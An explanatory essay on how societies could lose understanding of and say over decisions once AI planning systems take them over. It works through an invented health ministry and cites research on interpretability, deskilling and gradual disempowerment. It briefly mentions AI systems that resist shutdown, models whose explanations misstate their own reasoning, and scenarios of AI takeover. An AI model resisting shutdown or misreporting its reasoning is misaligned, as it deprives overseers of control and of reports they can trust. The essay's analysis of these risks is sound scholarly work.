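# Loss of human intellectual authority to machines, and whether it is a different harm from unemployment

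## What it means for people to lose intellectual authority

People have intellectual authority when they can understand the decisions their society makes collectively, judge them for themselves, and have that judgement count. For more than a century, novelists, scientists and politicians have worried that machines might take this authority away just by becoming so good at allocating resources and planning ahead that people no longer understand what happens to them or have a say in it. Public discussion of such machines usually focuses on jobs and gives less attention to the loss of authority. Philosophers and researchers disagree about how losing authority relates to losing work.

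Suppose a health ministry runs a country's hospitals, and its planners decide each year where to build clinics, which drugs to buy and how many nurses to train. The ministry adopts a planning system. For two years the planners also draw up their own plan and compare results. The system's plans lead to shorter waits and fewer deaths for lack of a bed, so the ministry stops funding the parallel plan. The planners still review the system's plans and sometimes amend them, until an audit finds that their amendments made things worse more often than better. The people who knew how to build a plan from scratch retire. After ten years, the minister signs every plan, but nobody at the ministry can explain why any of them is good. When a member of parliament asks why her town is losing its maternity ward, the minister can only say that the last nine plans worked out well.

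The health service in this story works very well, and nobody is out of work, because the ministry has kept its planners on full pay to answer letters and check the formatting.

### Understanding, judgement and the power to change a decision

Understanding a decision means knowing the reasons for it well enough to say what would have changed it. The minister cannot do this, but most ministers sign papers they could not explain, and the problem is not new in government. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes a general pattern, with or without AI, in which many people and systems may help to form a judgement while a few people authorise it and answer for it. In the old ministry, the minister could send the member of parliament to an official who knew why the ward was closing, and the member could find a retired official to say that the first one was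 wrong. The new ministry has no official who knows why. Understanding in this sense belongs to a society more than to each person in it, so it is enough that some people have it and that others can reach and question them.

Someone judges independently when she forms a view on her own grounds and could have disagreed with the machine. People can lose this ability and still understand what the machine tells them. Suppose a system attaches ten clear pages of explanation to every plan, and officials follow every line. If everything they know about the subject comes from those pages, they will agree with good plans and with bad plans that are well explained. A local midwife may not know how the system works, but if she knows that the road to the next hospital floods every winter, she has her own grounds for objecting to a plan that depends on it.

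Philosophers of knowledge disagree about how much weight a person should give to what she knows when a machine has the better record. Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes a position he calls AI preemptionism, on which the output of a reliable system should replace a person's own reasons. The argument for it is that if an adviser is reliably more accurate than you are, adding your weaker evidence to the adviser's answer risks making the result worse. Lange rejects this in favour of a "total evidence" view, on which the output is one weighty reason among the person's own. She should still defer by default, but she should hold back if the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or machine disagrees, or if she has reasons that the system plausibly did not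 consider, such as a flooded road.

Lange's exceptions only work if somebody can tell when they apply. By its tenth year the ministry has no rival forecaster who might disagree and nobody looking for recurring errors, so a rule of deferring except in Lange's four cases would in practice mean always deferring.

The minister still has the power to change the decision on paper, since the law lets her refuse to sign. But she has no grounds for refusing one plan rather than another and no alternative to propose, and the audit suggests that interfering will lead to deaths. Her veto therefore seems little more than a formality. A patients' group may be in the opposite position, understanding a hospital budget in detail and thinking it wrong but having no means of changing it. That problem is old and can arise without machines. The minister, by contrast, has kept her legal power, but it means little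 because she lacks understanding and independent judgement.

### The doctor and the judge

The word "authority" covers two things that the ministry treated as one. A person has epistemic authority when their word is good reason to believe something. A doctor who tells a patient that a lump is harmless has this kind of authority, but she cannot force the patient to have an operation. Political authority is the right to make decisions that bind others. When a judge orders a builder to pay a client £20,000, the builder has to pay, even if he still believes, correctly, that the judge misread the contract.

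The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) makes the same division under other names. A theoretical authority's judgement is a reason for belief, and a practical authority's directive is a reason for action. According to the entry, most theorists think a legitimate authority's directives bind people because of their source, whatever their content. Epistemic authority doesn't have this feature. Lange borrows a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, on which an epistemic authority is someone you rightly believe to be in a much better position than you in some domain, and able and prepared to help you reach your goals there. The definition doesn't mention ruling anyone, and Lange thinks some AI systems already play this role.

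The philosopher David Estlund called the mistake of inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. In an exchange on Cato Unbound (2006), he considered the suggestion, which he thought the economist Bryan Caplan might make, that economists should get more votes because they know best. Estlund replied, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His point does not depend on doubting the expert. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which those are, but he still denies that a right to rule follows. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter takes up the harder question of whether some further principle could connect knowing better with a right to rule, and observes that political decisions often concern complex issues on which there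 is no sufficiently robust expertise to appeal to.

The ministry's system had such expertise, at least by the measures the ministry used. Its plans had been better for two years, so the planners had good reason to expect the next one to be better too. No law gave the system the right to decide anything, and nobody decided that it should. The ministry came to follow its plans because nobody could find a reason to refuse them.

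### Allocation, planning and the loop

The decisions at stake are mostly of two sorts. Allocation is deciding who gets what, such as which patient receives a kidney or which family gets a flat. Planning is deciding what a society will build, fund or produce, which determines what it can allocate later. People lose their say over the two in different ways. A patient who is denied a kidney knows it, and can ask why and perhaps appeal. But when a ministry does not build a clinic, nobody notifies the people who will live an hour from the nearest hospital twelve years later as a result.

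*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) describes several cases in which AI systems produce good output but still fall short. A system may classify benefit claims correctly while claimants have no real way to challenge the rule. It may allocate resources without discrimination in a community that never had a say in the goal, or recommend statistically sound care to a patient who can neither understand nor contest the trade-off. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), people see decisions without comprehensible reasons as arbitrary even when the decisions are correct. This claim concerns people's perceptions and leaves open whether they would be right to object.

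How much say people keep is often described by where they stand in relation to "the loop". John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, takes the terms from the debate over military drones. With a human in the loop, a robot selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, nobody oversees it. Danaher applies the same terms to a tax office. With officials in the loop, software picks people to audit only when an official asks. With officials on the loop, it constantly sorts through the records and issues recommendations or even court summonses, and officials choose whether to carry them out. With officials out of the loop, the office leaves everything to the software.

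These terms describe a procedure and are a poor guide to intellectual authority. The ministry has a human in the loop throughout, because no plan takes effect without a signature, so on paper nothing changes between year one and year ten. Danaher notes that where a system relies on factors too complex for people to understand, those in or on the loop may be unable to second-guess it. People can also keep intellectual authority when they are out of the loop. If a computer pays every family a flat sum per child and no official looks at any payment, any parent can still check the sum, and parliament can change it the next year.

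### What the loss is not

The planning system in the example has no ambitions and does what the ministry bought it to do. Danaher makes a similar disclaimer about algocracy, his word for governance organised by computer algorithms that structure and limit what people in it can do. He argues that algocracy threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, and his argument does not require computers to seize control.

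Losing intellectual authority also differs from living under a dictatorship, including one that runs on AI. A dictator's subjects lose the power to change decisions, but they can judge him and may understand his motives very well. The dictator's own human judgement also still counts. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes a group of people using AI to seize power, AI systems seizing power themselves, and AI spreading into so many activities that the world becomes too complex for people to understand or shape. His paper is about the second, but the invented ministry is a small instance of the third, which he sets aside. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for a state in which humans no longer influence the shape of civilisation, even through the whims of a single dictator. A country in which every ministry worked like the invented one would be partway to that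 state.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, drew much the same boundaries in July 2025 at the Federal Reserve's *Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). Asked what kept him up at night, he named an adversary who gets superintelligence first and misuses it, systems that resist being turned off, and a case he found harder to imagine, in which models "kind of accidentally take over the world". In this last case nobody is malevolent, but people come to rely on systems they cannot follow, and a president of the United States can do no better than accept a recommendation he does not understand. Altman conceded that handing over the decision might be the right choice in each individual case.

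Altman gave a short-term example of the same thing, young people who say they cannot make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything. This case is better treated separately, because someone who follows a chatbot's advice about her own life can take back the judgement she has given up, while the people in the town with the maternity ward never chose the planning system and cannot opt out of it. The first may well contribute to the second, since people who are out of practice at making decisions might be slower to notice when a ministry is too. But Altman offered no evidence for this and said only that OpenAI was studying young people's reliance on ChatGPT.

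### Forster, Wiener and Kissinger

The worry is older than computers. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) imagines a future in which each person lives alone in an underground room while a worldwide Machine provides food, air, music and conversation. Nobody is poor or feels idle. Vashti, the protagonist, spends her days lecturing and exchanging ideas with friends. But the "master brains" who designed the Machine have died, each of their successors has mastered only part of the instructions, and there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". A famous lecturer warns his audience against first-hand ideas. When Vashti complains about a fault in her music, the Committee of the Mending Apparatus promises to forward her complaint to the Central Committee, which accepts none from individuals. Even the Central Committee does not cause the changes it announces.

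Then the Machine breaks down, and since nobody can repair it, civilisation ends. This limits the story's use as a test, because a reader cannot tell whether it was bad in itself that nobody understood the Machine, or bad only because nobody could repair it.

Half a century later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed real machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), including draughts programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He wrote that programming of this kind removes from the designer and operator "an effective understanding" of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions. His main concern was speed. He allowed that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but this could happen generations after it had acted, too late for their criticism to be of use. He compared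 the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. The minister with her unused veto is in a similar state. Wiener's own examples end badly, though, as Forster's does. The owner of an automated bottle factory sets it to maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it.

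In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger worried about machines that misread their instructions, but also about machines that succeed. He had been struck by AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go with moves no human had conceived, and he asked what would happen if AI reached the goals people set but could not explain why its actions were the best ones. Societies might then be "no longer able to interpret the world they inhabit" in terms that meant anything to them. Kissinger admitted that he lacked technical competence, and this part of the essay consists largely of questions. He did not say exactly what would be bad about such a society if its people were healthy and well fed.

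### A harm of its own, or unemployment under another name

There is a decent case that losing intellectual authority is not a separate harm from unemployment. The planners understood hospitals because they planned them, and they lost that understanding when the machine took over the work, so perhaps what the country lost is one of the things people lose when they lose their jobs. Unemployment might also reduce people's authority by weakening their bargaining power, if governments listen to people mainly because they need their labour and taxes. Some researchers treat both losses as parts of a single process, gradual disempowerment, in which AI displaces human labour and human decision-making together. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presents this process as more than a threat to jobs.

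However, the planners in the example kept their jobs, and the townspeople never had planning jobs to lose. The townspeople used to live under decisions that somebody could explain to them and somebody else could dispute. They no longer do, and paying everyone a salary would not bring that back. But if the ward should close, and the new plan will save more mothers and babies than any plan the old officials could have drawn up, it is not obvious how much the townspeople have lost, or whether that kind of loss should weigh against the lives saved.

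## How people stop understanding the systems that decide for them

If a ministry uses software to plan which maternity wards to close, the minister might be unable to tell a member of parliament why her town is losing its ward, for any of three reasons. The company that sold the software may keep its workings secret. The ministry may have the code and the data but employ nobody trained to read them. Or it may have the code, the data and the engineers, and still be unable to explain why the plan closes this ward and keeps the one in the next town open, because the plan came out of billions of small calculations that no person could follow. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished these sources of opacity in a 2016 article on machine learning, the practice of building software by fitting it to data instead of writing out its rules.

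### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

Secrecy is the easiest of the three to fix, because people impose it and can lift it. A ministry can refuse to buy a system it may not inspect, and a parliament can make disclosure a condition of public use. In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain points out that inventors must publish a technique to patent it and that builders must file their plans with the city. He suggests that companies might likewise have to deposit hidden data sets and algorithms with a third party once the public depends on them. Some secrecy is defensible, because a tax office that published its exact method for choosing whom to audit would help people evade tax, but an inspector or a judge could still see the method in confidence.

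Lack of training has been a problem for as long as government has been specialised. Solving it requires enough people trained in statistics, inside and outside the ministry, who have time to examine the systems and some reason to speak up. Governments know how to do this, though it costs money and takes years.

An AI system can be too complex to understand even when its workings are public and the person studying it is an expert. Large AI systems are mostly neural networks, programs made up of a great many numbers that a training process has adjusted until the output is good. An engineer with full access can print every number and follow any single multiplication, but she has no description of the whole that is short enough to keep in her head and accurate enough to predict what the system will do next. A ministry can avoid the problem by choosing a simpler system, but Zittrain describes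 machine learning systems that offer explanations as rare exceptions, sometimes less accurate than the rest. Otherwise it has to hope for tools that can summarise a complex system faithfully.

A campaigner may meet all three obstacles in turn. She wins a court case for access to the code, raises money for experts to read it, and then learns that they cannot tell her why the ward is closing either.

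### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks produce their output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps by which one of the company's Claude models answered short prompts. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found internal activity that corresponded to Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. They then replaced that activity with the activity corresponding to California, and the model's answer changed to Sacramento. Their explanation predicted this change, which is good evidence that the Texas step helped produce the original answer.

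A language model's explanation of its own reasoning can be unreliable. Lindsey and colleagues found that a model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. If a hospital used a model to produce a plan, the explanation attached might also give reasons that played no part in producing it.

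These methods have narrow limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic reported that understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. The ministry's system would be working from the records of a whole health service. Developers claim only a modest understanding of their models as a whole. Arbesman's *‘Naches’ for our Machines* quotes Anthropic comparing its models to living things, which the simple process of evolution has made extremely intricate. It also quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which reports finding small mechanisms inside its models but no full description of their overall behaviour, and adds that results get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

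Another approach is to teach people some of what a network has learned, without trying to describe the whole network. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, showed in 2018 that popular methods for interpreting neural networks did not explain how the networks worked. She later turned to AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. According to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a book excerpt by the science journalist Grace Huckins, Kim picked out several concepts in AlphaZero's play that were new to people and checked that a weaker network could learn them. She then showed grandmasters positions from games in which AlphaZero had used them. The grandmasters got better at solving such positions, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the idea behind the moves.

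Kim doubts how far this carries over. Chess puzzles have no obvious equivalent in science, and she thinks scientists would hardly be content to solve problems by a method they could not explain to colleagues. An official defending a hospital plan in parliament also needs to explain it. The physicist Mario Krenn, quoted in the same excerpt, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, which he calls "absolutely unacceptable". But he thinks tools that break the solutions into manageable pieces could solve this problem, and that neural networks might well be those tools.

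Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* distinguishes seeing what happens inside a model from understanding its output. Top chess programs often choose moves that the best players cannot make sense of, though everyone can see the moves. Suppose a ministry uses a model to plan hospital services, and a member of parliament wants to know why a ward is closing. If a tool could show that the main reasons are falling births and a new motorway that will bring the next hospital closer, she could check whether anyone is building the motorway. If the true explanation is forty thousand small considerations, none of which matters much alone, even a perfect tool could only list them all, and she still would not understand the decision. Nobody has shown which case is more common for national plans.

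### Horvitz and West on falling understanding

Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in a 2026 editorial in *Science* that human understanding of AI is losing ground. They describe "a narrowing window to understand AI", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai reports three trends that worry them. AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems, in ways so complex that people can hardly tell why the resulting systems behave as they do. Many systems now work together, and their messages to each other may drift away from human language and ways of thinking. AI systems are also getting better at inferring from people's online behaviour what they like, what they fear and whether they crave recognition.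 Horvitz and West think the greatest danger comes from this loss of understanding, more than from AI's growing power. They fear it could put AI beyond human oversight and damage personal autonomy, democratic decisions and trust in institutions.

The first two trends add complexity that ordinary disclosure would not fix. If engineers wrote a planning system, the ministry can at least ask them what they were trying to do, but if another AI system wrote it, there may be nobody to ask. Arbesman quotes an anonymous Reddit post by a programmer whose company had required all code to go through AI agents. A year later the code was about three times as large and, the programmer wrote, "nobody can explain how most of it works". One post is weak evidence of how common this is, but it shows how a company could reach that state with trained staff and without any secrecy.

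The third trend, better prediction of people, differs from the others because a system could predict people very well and still be easy to understand. But a planning system that could predict which towns will protest, and which kind of explanation will calm them, would make it harder for officials and townspeople to form their own views.

Understanding may not be falling in absolute terms. People know more about neural networks than they used to, and researchers in 2025 could trace steps inside a model that nobody could trace in 2018. Horvitz and West's argument is stronger as a claim about proportions, that the systems are growing and spreading faster than people learn about them. The proportion probably matters more to someone whose town is losing its ward, because she needs somebody to understand this system now, and researchers' understanding of an older, smaller one does not help her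 much.

### Answers without explanations

People have long used things that they do not understand. According to its leaflet, nobody knows how the drug modafinil keeps people awake. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but an explanation of how it works came only in 1995. Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for a society's use of an answer before it has the explanation, which may come quickly, a century later, or never. He does not think this is always a mistake, and says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its workings were unknown. But he argues that machine learning spreads the habit from drug discovery to almost everything, because it produces predictions that work without producing a theory. Medicine is also relying less on theory. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, describes a new generation of drugs, close to going on sale, that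 researchers found by searching enormous data sets instead of starting from a hypothesis. He expects the method to save many lives.

One of Zittrain's worries about intellectual debt is that people who do not know why something works cannot tell when it will stop working. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology changed a photograph of a cat in a way no person would notice, and Google's image recognition software classified it, with complete confidence, as guacamole. That software is now old, but the problem is general. Someone who recognises cats by their whiskers and ears can guess what sort of picture might fool her, but the software's builders could not guess what would fool it because they had no theory of its mistakes.

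Unexplained systems also interact. In 2011 a biologist noticed a used book about flies listed on Amazon for about $1.7 million. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, and the rival's software set its price at 1.27059 times the first seller's. Each rule made sense alone, since the first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper and the other apparently planned to buy the book from the first if an order came in. Together the rules raised the price by about 27% in every round. Systems at a health ministry and a transport ministry could interact in a similar way. One might close a ward because there is a bus to the next town, while the other cancels the bus because few people travel that way.

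Zittrain worries most about the effect on research. Companies hold much of the data and may be satisfied with answers that work, so the scientists who would want to find the missing explanation never see the problem. He proposes a public balance sheet of intellectual debt, which would record where a society relies on answers it cannot explain, so that researchers can start with the dangerous ones. Some of this debt is harmless, such as an AI-generated pizza recipe that tastes good for unknown reasons. After ten years, the ministry would rely on many unexplained answers and have little idea how many.

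A theory is useful even when a system's answers are right, because it helps people recognize when those answers may need to change. If planners believe that a maternity ward is unsafe below a certain number of births, they know to reconsider when the number of births changes or when a new kind of monitor makes small wards safer. A planning system may well adjust to the monitor too, but if it does not, planners without a theory of their own have no expectation to check its plan against.

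### Checking a proof without following it

Mathematics is the best case for relying on answers that people do not understand, because a proof is either correct or not. In 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The main idea came from the AI, and leading mathematicians then verified it, according to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 helped prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of how much quantum computers can speed up calculation, according to 72news.ru. Mathematicians receive such results faster than they can absorb them.

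Mathematicians can also verify proofs with a program called a proof checker, which reads a proof written in a formal language and tests whether each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed list of rules. The part that applies the rules can be short enough for a person to read. To trust a theorem that passes, people need to trust that part and make sure the formal statement of the theorem means what they think it means. They do not need to follow the proof, which could run to a million lines.

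In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, asked users of a proof checker called Lean to verify a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he was not quite certain of the argument and doubted that others had worked through the details. They confirmed the part that troubled him within about six months and finished in 2022. Scholze said the work had also taught him what made the proof succeed. The check came before full understanding and helped to produce it. But the people doing the checking had to take the argument apart by hand, which an AI system could now do without them.

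Whether a checked proof is enough depends on what people want the theorem for. An engineer who needs the result for a calculation can rely completely on a checked proof. Mathematicians usually want more, since they hope a proof will show them why the result holds and what else might be true. Krenn holds that the whole aim of physics is to understand things from first principles, and Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* similarly argues that the deeper purpose of science is understanding and that useful results are only part of it. If mathematics filled up with checked proofs that nobody understood, it would lose some of that understanding even though it would not be full of errors.

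### Why a budget has no proof checker

People can check some parts of a budget this way. Suppose a district has £4 million and 60 staff to spend on clinics and ambulance stations, which cost £1 million each. A clinic needs 10 staff and saves two lives a year, while a station needs 20 staff and saves three. A planning system proposes two of each, which uses all the money and staff and saves ten lives a year. Let x be the number of clinics and y the number of stations. The money limit is x + y ≤ 4, and the staff limit, counting staff in tens, is x + 2y ≤ 6. Adding the two gives 2x + 3y ≤ 10. Since 2x + 3y is the number of lives saved each year, no plan within the limits can save more than ten.

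For allocation problems in which costs and benefits simply add up, software can use what mathematicians call duality to supply a multiplier for each limit along with its plan. Adding up the limits, each weighted by its multiplier, proves that no better plan exists, even if there are millions of variables. This proof can be checked with basic arithmetic, without knowing how the system found the plan.

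The addition proves that the plan is best if a clinic saves two lives a year. If a clinic saves four, then four clinics would save sixteen lives and the proposed plan only fourteen. The proof would still be valid, but it would be based on a wrong number. People can only learn how many lives a clinic saves by observing, sometimes for years. The proof also assumes that the district should count only lives saved. The town may care about how far a woman in labour has to travel in winter, and no calculation can determine how much that should matter. Nor would a correct calculation settle whether a government may impose a plan on people who cannot understand it.

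The ministry relied on a track record instead of a proof. This is sensible, and most people trust their doctor on much the same basis. But a track record, unlike a check of the case at hand, is evidence from other cases, and the next one may be unusual. Some results are also slow to appear, and nobody will know for a decade whether this year's closures were wise. The ministry's record stopped being informative once officials no longer drew up a parallel plan, because the ministry could then see how the system's plans turned out but not how any other plan would have.

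The old planners had no proof checker either, and their plans contained estimates that turned out to be wrong and aims that nobody had voted for. But officials could ask each other for the estimates and argue over them one at a time. Checking a budget therefore depends on people staying good at making rival estimates.

### What happens to skill when machines do the work

The best-known evidence on whether people lose skills when they rely on AI comes from doctors. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors are often judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, as part of a trial in which doctors had the software for some examinations and not for others. Budzyń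 and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for a professional society, reports that the 19 doctors had on average 28 years of experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex and several other factors.

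The study was observational. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed, that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, and that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which later patients went without the software. The known difference in sex probably does not explain the fall in detection, since the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but the groups may have differed in ways nobody recorded. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with other measures, which did not fall significantly. That objection seems weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This was about a fifth, roughly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. However, the number of advanced adenomas,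 the more dangerous kind, did not change.

A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The seven less experienced doctors found at least one in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The change from the first phase to the last was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

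Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations, so they may have fallen into the habit of waiting for it to point things out, and that habit may fade once they stop using it. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software, since they did no better with it than without it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, so it would miss a loss confined to those. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than thirty examinations in the last phase, and they had also had up to two years to improve with practice, which could hide a loss. A three-year Japanese study found that detection without the software held steady. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls this a reassuring signal, but practice could have hidden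 a loss there too.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, calls the Polish result a "signal", meaning a finding that rests on a single study or a weak design and still needs a proper test. That seems about right, though many doctors hold a much stronger view. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

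One possible response is that this doesn't matter, because patients do better as long as the software is on. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre put this view as "who cares if more cancer is identified", and gave the opposing view that a biased system left unsupervised could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. The first view is quite strong for a hospital that can count on having the software. It is weaker where people also need their unaided skill to judge the machine, as planners do. Sánchez reports that the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

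Experiments outside medicine are shorter but better controlled. Grace Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people for three randomised experiments of about 15 minutes each, according to Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026). In the first, 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems, and half of the people could use a chatbot. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved fewer of these and skipped more. A second experiment with 667 people had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that in the third, on reading comprehension, people who had lost the chatbot solved 76% of the final problems, compared with 89% for the others.

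Fifteen minutes is too short for anyone to forget fractions. The participants may have been annoyed or stopped trying once the easy way disappeared, and there was no penalty for skipping. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues more generally that results like these do not establish a lasting loss of skill. They are better evidence about effort, which the ministry also needs from its planners.

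The effect depends partly on how people use the machine. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high-school students ordinary lessons, a chatbot that would supply answers, or an AI tutor that pushed them to work through the problem. Compared with students who had ordinary lessons, those with the chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in an exam without it. Those with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and did no worse in the exam. Tsipursky also mentions a field study in which inexperienced employees seemed to keep what they had learned with AI. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone, but how much they had kept thinking independently predicted their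 skill better than how often they had asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with.

None of these studies involved planning for a society, and the ministry lost its expertise through retirement rather than through a few months of using a machine. When its planners retired, nobody trained replacements, because there was no longer any work to train them on. The school experiment is probably a closer comparison than the colonoscopy studies, since it is about skills that people never acquire. But the Polish hospitals kept some examinations free of the machine, so researchers could count what the doctors found on their own. The ministry could have learned the same about its planners by continuing to pay for a parallel plan, but by the usual standards of public spending that was an obvious thing to cut.

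## How human judgement drops out of collective decisions

Cutting the parallel plan was one sensible decision by one ministry. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could lose influence over their own affairs through a long series of such decisions, even if no AI system ever tried to gain power.

### Why institutions have needed people

The argument has six steps and starts from a fairly optimistic view of the present. Governments, markets and other large institutions mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that this will continue. Someone in a rich country can count on buying coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn their living by supplying it. They supply it because she can pay, and she can pay mainly because somebody finds her work worth paying for. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about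 70% of economic output, and the share of output that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century.

People keep institutions on their side deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also without meaning to, because institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, even if it never holds an election. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because, two generations earlier, their autocratic governments had needed to invest in education. They think people underrate institutions' dependence on people because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

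If AI can do the labour and the thinking, both protections weaken. A strike achieves little when machines can do the strikers' jobs, and shoppers who earn less have less influence over what shops sell. AI systems may also follow bad incentives more effectively than people do, so a company that makes money by keeping children on their phones at night could get much better at it. Trouble in one institution then spreads to others, since companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to campaign against laws that would stop them. Finally, people become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which is how Kulveit and colleagues define disempowerment. In the worst case, they can no longer secure food and shelter.

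Much depends on whether institutions serve people mainly because they need them or because people can vote. Pensioners do little paid work and do not serve in armies, yet many democracies treat them well, apparently because they vote in large numbers. This suggests that votes alone can protect a group whose labour nobody needs. But today's workers may support pensions partly because they expect to draw one, in which case pensioners still benefit from the state's need for workers. Countries that live on oil revenue and hardly need taxpayers are probably a better test of whether votes alone are enough.

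When a ministry needs officials to do its work, their judgement also carries weight, even if they have no formal veto. An official who thinks a hospital plan is wrong can refuse to draft it, resign, or tell a newspaper. A ministry that needs forty planners to produce a plan therefore has to persuade most of them that it is reasonable. If an automated system produces the plan, the ministry has to persuade only the minister.

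### Competition and the decision not to learn

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to be a major reason people are removed from decisions. CBS News illustrates the idea with an invented company, Hammer Co., whose owner can buy AI agents to run the business side and robots that make hammers faster than her workers do. Suppose she buys both but keeps a few managers to check every steel order. A rival lets its agents order directly, so when the price drops at three in the morning, the rival buys and she does not. She can drop the check, or keep it and slowly lose customers. Either way, a smaller share of the world's hammers comes from companies where a person approves the orders.

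This holds even if every owner would prefer to keep people involved. Other differences also favour machines. Training a human expert takes years, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for machines.

The argument is weaker where human checks are worth their cost. If the managers at Hammer Co. occasionally catch an order that would have ruined the company, competition favours keeping them. Competition removes the checks that cost a company more than they save it. Some of these, such as a lender's review of whether a borrower can afford a loan, protect other people. The health ministry, by contrast, has no competitor that could take over its hospitals. According to The Decoder's *Study warns*, a summary of the paper, Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between countries, administrative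 efficiency and a desire for more control to drive governments instead. A ministry under pressure from its auditors probably changes more slowly than a company under pressure from its rivals, and voters can tell it to stop.

People may also stop training for decisions that machines cannot yet make well. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. An 18-year-old who expects software to plan hospitals in ten years has little reason to study health planning. A university that sees applications fall closes the course, and a ministry that cannot recruit planners buys the software. The ministry then depends on the software even if it plans hospitals less well than the student expected.

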